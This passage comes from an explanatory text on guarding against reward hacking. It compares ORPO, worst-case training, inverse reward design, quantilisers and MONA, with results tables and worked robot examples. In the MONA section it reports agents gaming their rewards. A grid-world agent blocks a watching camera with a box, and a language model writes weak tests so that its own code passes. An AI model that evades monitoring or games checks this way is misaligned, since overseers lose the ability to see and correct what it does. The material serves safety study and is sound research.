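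Because the formula is exact, the guarantee is at least as good as ORPO's. With c = 0.8, χ² = 1 and a proxy gain of 0.9, it is 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.375 for ORPO. But both guarantees are positive exactly when the proxy gain exceeds √(1 − c²) × √χ², so the new method also leaves the cleaning robot lazy.

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods, again with five runs each. The worst-case columns give the gain over the base policy in standard deviations and exclude behaviour that the base policy never shows.

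| Environment | True return, base policy | True return, ORPO | True return, worst-case training | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
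| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

Worst-case training did better than ORPO in every worst-case comparison, but worst-case performance is what it optimises. ORPO had the higher true return in three of the five environments. In the pandemic environment, ORPO ended with a lower true return than the base policy, which did not happen in Laidlaw and colleagues' own tests.

Every worst-case figure in the table is negative, so the theorem guarantees no improvement for any of these policies. Their true returns mostly rose because the true rewards were much more favourable than the worst ones in the set. Training also did not find the maximum of its objective, since following the base policy would have scored zero.

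The network that estimates visit ratios causes part of the problem. Liu and colleagues found that the original ORPO trained this network too little, so ORPO's policies still visited some states that the base policy never visits. Training the network longer roughly halved such visits in the traffic environment and raised ORPO's return in the pandemic environment to −11.06. But it lowered the return to −799 in the traffic environment and to 7.96 in the tomato environment.

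The designer also has to choose c. Liu and colleagues trained both methods with nine values of c from 0.1 to 0.9. The table shows how many of the nine policies from each method had a higher true return than the base policy.

| Environment | ORPO | Worst-case training |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 7 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Pandemic | 2 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Blood glucose | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Tomatoes | 0 of 9 | 5 of 9 |

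Most settings made the outcome worse, so a designer who guessed c would more often have done harm than good. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ORPO, because the nine values correspond to a narrow range of penalties and its users would normally search a wider one.

Liu and colleagues picked the value with the best worst-case return, which can be found without knowing the true reward. For blood glucose they chose 0.9 this way and got a true return of −48.2 thousand, but 0.8 would have given −33.3 thousand. They also suggest estimating c from a sample with known true rewards. If 100 independent samples have a correlation of 0.5, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.34 to 0.63. Successive steps of one episode are not independent, so 100 of them would give a wider interval.

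A variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars. The worst reward is then a short list of weights, so the designer can see which features her proxy fails to protect. This variant had the best pandemic result, −9.90. But its worst-case result over such weighted sums got worse when the evaluation used the true reward's features, one of which the proxy lacked. In traffic it fell from 0.20 to −0.12, slightly below ordinary worst-case training at −0.06. In the pandemic it fell from 0.65 to −0.17, still well above ordinary worst-case training at −1.11.

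### Reading the proxy as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' inverse reward design does not need a base policy. It treats the proxy as evidence about what the designer wanted, given the environment she had in mind when she wrote it. A proxy is more probable if, in that environment, it leads to behaviour with a high true return:

probability of the proxy ∝ exp(b × true return of the behaviour it produces there).

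The number b measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The agent uses Bayes' rule to combine this formula with prior probabilities for the possible true rewards, then plans cautiously for the rewards that remain plausible.

For example, suppose the engineer who forgot about lava wrote a proxy that gives a reward of −2 for each step on grass and −1 for each step on anything else. She had in mind a map with two routes to the target, a 10-step dirt path and a 6-step grass shortcut. On that map, her proxy makes the robot take the dirt path.

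The robot initially considers two true costs for grass, 1 and 3, equally likely. If grass cost 1, the shortcut would cost only 6, so a competent designer with b = 1, choosing between a proxy that leads to the path and one that leads to the shortcut, would pick the first with probability 0.018. If grass cost 3, that probability would be almost 1. The robot therefore becomes 98 per cent sure that grass costs 3.

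It also considers two possible penalties for lava, 1 and 100. Her map had no lava, so the proxy would have produced the same true return under either penalty, and the two remain equally likely.

The robot is now given a new map, where it can cross 5 squares of lava or walk round on 15 squares of dirt. If it took the proxy reward literally, it would cross, because the penalty is 5 for crossing and 15 for walking round. But the true penalty for crossing might be 500, so a robot that plans for the worst plausible reward walks round.

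Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran small proof-of-concept simulations on such maps, in which agents using inverse reward design avoided lava far more reliably than agents that took the proxy literally. The method also requires a description of the world that distinguishes lava from dirt, a set of candidate rewards that includes roughly the right one, and a correct account of which environments the designer considered. If the designer did consider lava and decided it was harmless, the robot draws the wrong conclusion.

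The robot's caution wastes effort whenever something new is harmless. If the 5 squares had been carpet, it would have walked 10 extra steps without avoiding any harm.

### Quantilisers

*Quantilizers* (Taylor, 2016) proposes a simple limit on optimisation. A quantiliser ranks plans from a trusted source, such as a person's usual behaviour, by their proxy reward. It then picks at random from the top fraction q, with each plan's probability proportional to how often the source would use it.

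No plan then becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted source. So for any cost that is never negative, including costs that the designer has not thought of,

expected cost ≤ (expected cost under the trusted source) / q.

If a trusted source is equally likely to produce any of 1,000 plans, one of which would cause damage of 1,000, its expected damage is 1. If the proxy ranks that plan first, a maximiser chooses it and causes damage of 1,000. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 instead picks at random from the 100 top-ranked plans, so its expected damage is 10, which equals the bound.

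No rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected proxy return than a quantiliser. A rule that made some plan more than 1/q times as likely would break the guarantee if only that plan incurred a cost. A quantiliser gives the highest-ranked plans as much probability as this limit allows, which maximises expected proxy return.

If the proxy is right, this quantiliser can do almost as well as a maximiser. When plan values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, plans from the trusted source average 0.5, the quantiliser's average about 0.95 and a maximiser's almost 1. The quantiliser loses more value when only one plan in a million is any good.

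The designer doesn't need to estimate the correlation, but she must know that the trusted source is safe enough that she would accept 1/q times its expected harm. She must also apply the limit to whole plans, because an agent that quantilises each action separately with q = 0.1 could make a sequence of three actions 1,000 times as likely as it is under the trusted source.

### Optimising one step at a time

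*MONA* (Farquhar et al., 2025) addresses hacks that take several steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at one step also strengthens the earlier actions that made it possible, which is how the robot learns to empty its bin.

MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) trains an agent to maximise only the reward for its current step plus an overseer's score for how useful the step looks for the future. What happens after the step does not affect how training rewards it.

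The cleaning robot behaves well under this rule even if the overseer always gives a score of 0, because a robot that maximises only its immediate reward still tidies. The overseer's approval becomes necessary when useful work is rewarded only later. A robot that must fetch a mop before it can clean gets no immediate reward for fetching it, so it will do so only if the overseer approves.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on two tasks for language models and one grid world. In one language task, the model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, so it could make the second step easier by writing weak tests. In the grid world, the agent pushed boxes into a hole while a camera watched, and under ordinary training it learned to block the camera with a box so that it could push in more boxes than it should. MONA avoided the multi-step hacks that ordinary reinforcement learning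 produced in all three settings, and nobody had to detect the hacks first.

MONA does not stop an agent from exploiting a reward flaw within a single step. If the overseer approves of a harmful step, the agent learns to take it. The agent also gives up any strategy whose value the overseer cannot see in advance, including strategies better than the overseer's own.

### What each method gives up

We can compare the methods directly on the robot's endless task with g = 0.9. For the quantiliser, the trusted source picks uniformly from the four policies that always take the same action in a given room, and q = 0.5. The last column shows what each agent would have earned if the proxy had been the true reward.

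| Method | True value | Value if the proxy had been right |
|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 4.97 | 4.52 |
| ORPO or worst-case training, lazy base policy, c = 0.19 | 7.56 | 1.37 |
| Quantiliser | 7.43 | 2.76 |
| MONA, approval always 0 | 9.89 | 0.99 |

MONA gives the best result with the flawed proxy and the worst with a correct one, because the only flaw here takes two steps to exploit. A different flaw could reverse this ranking. Inverse reward design has no row in the table because its plan depends on which rooms the designer had in mind.

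### When the visit counts come from a learned model

All the results so far assume true visit counts, or an agent that can collect episodes in the real environment. Liu and colleagues prove that the average error in their estimated visit ratios shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the error takes 16 times as many samples. Their theorem assumes that the samples come from the real environment, so it does not cover an agent that must predict its visits with a learned transition model.

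The model error d limits how far the predicted visit shares can be from the true ones, but it does not limit the error in χ². Suppose the base policy visits a dangerous state one time in a million, and the model predicts the same rate for a new policy that would actually visit it one time in 100. The predicted visit share is off by only about one percentage point, but the predicted χ² leaves out a contribution of about 100.

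If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the designer can still get a guarantee by allowing for the model's error. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument holds for any set of visit shares, whether or not a real policy produces them, so she can compute either bound using the base policy's shares from recordings and the new policy's shares from the model. By the simulation lemma, the new policy's true value is at most B below the value that the predicted shares imply, so she subtracts B from the guaranteed gain. With d = 0.01, B is 0.83 out of a maximum of 10 for g = 0.9, but 49.7 out of 100 for g = 0.99. Over long horizons, few guaranteed gains would be larger than B.

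Inverse reward design loses the same amount, because the return it computes for the worst plausible reward may be too high by B. A wrong model of the designer's original environment can also distort what the agent infers from the proxy. The agent would still be uncertain about lava, though, because that environment contained none.

The quantiliser's guarantee still holds in full with a learned model if the quantiliser chooses among complete policies. It uses the model only to rank them, and the limit on each policy's probability holds however bad the ranking is. A poor model can eliminate the benefit of quantilising, but the expected harm in the real environment stays within 1/q times that of the trusted source.

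An agent trained with MONA makes no long-range predictions, so errors in a learned model cannot build up over many steps in its planning. The overseer still has to predict where each step will lead, and the accuracy of her own model of the environment limits how good her approval can be.
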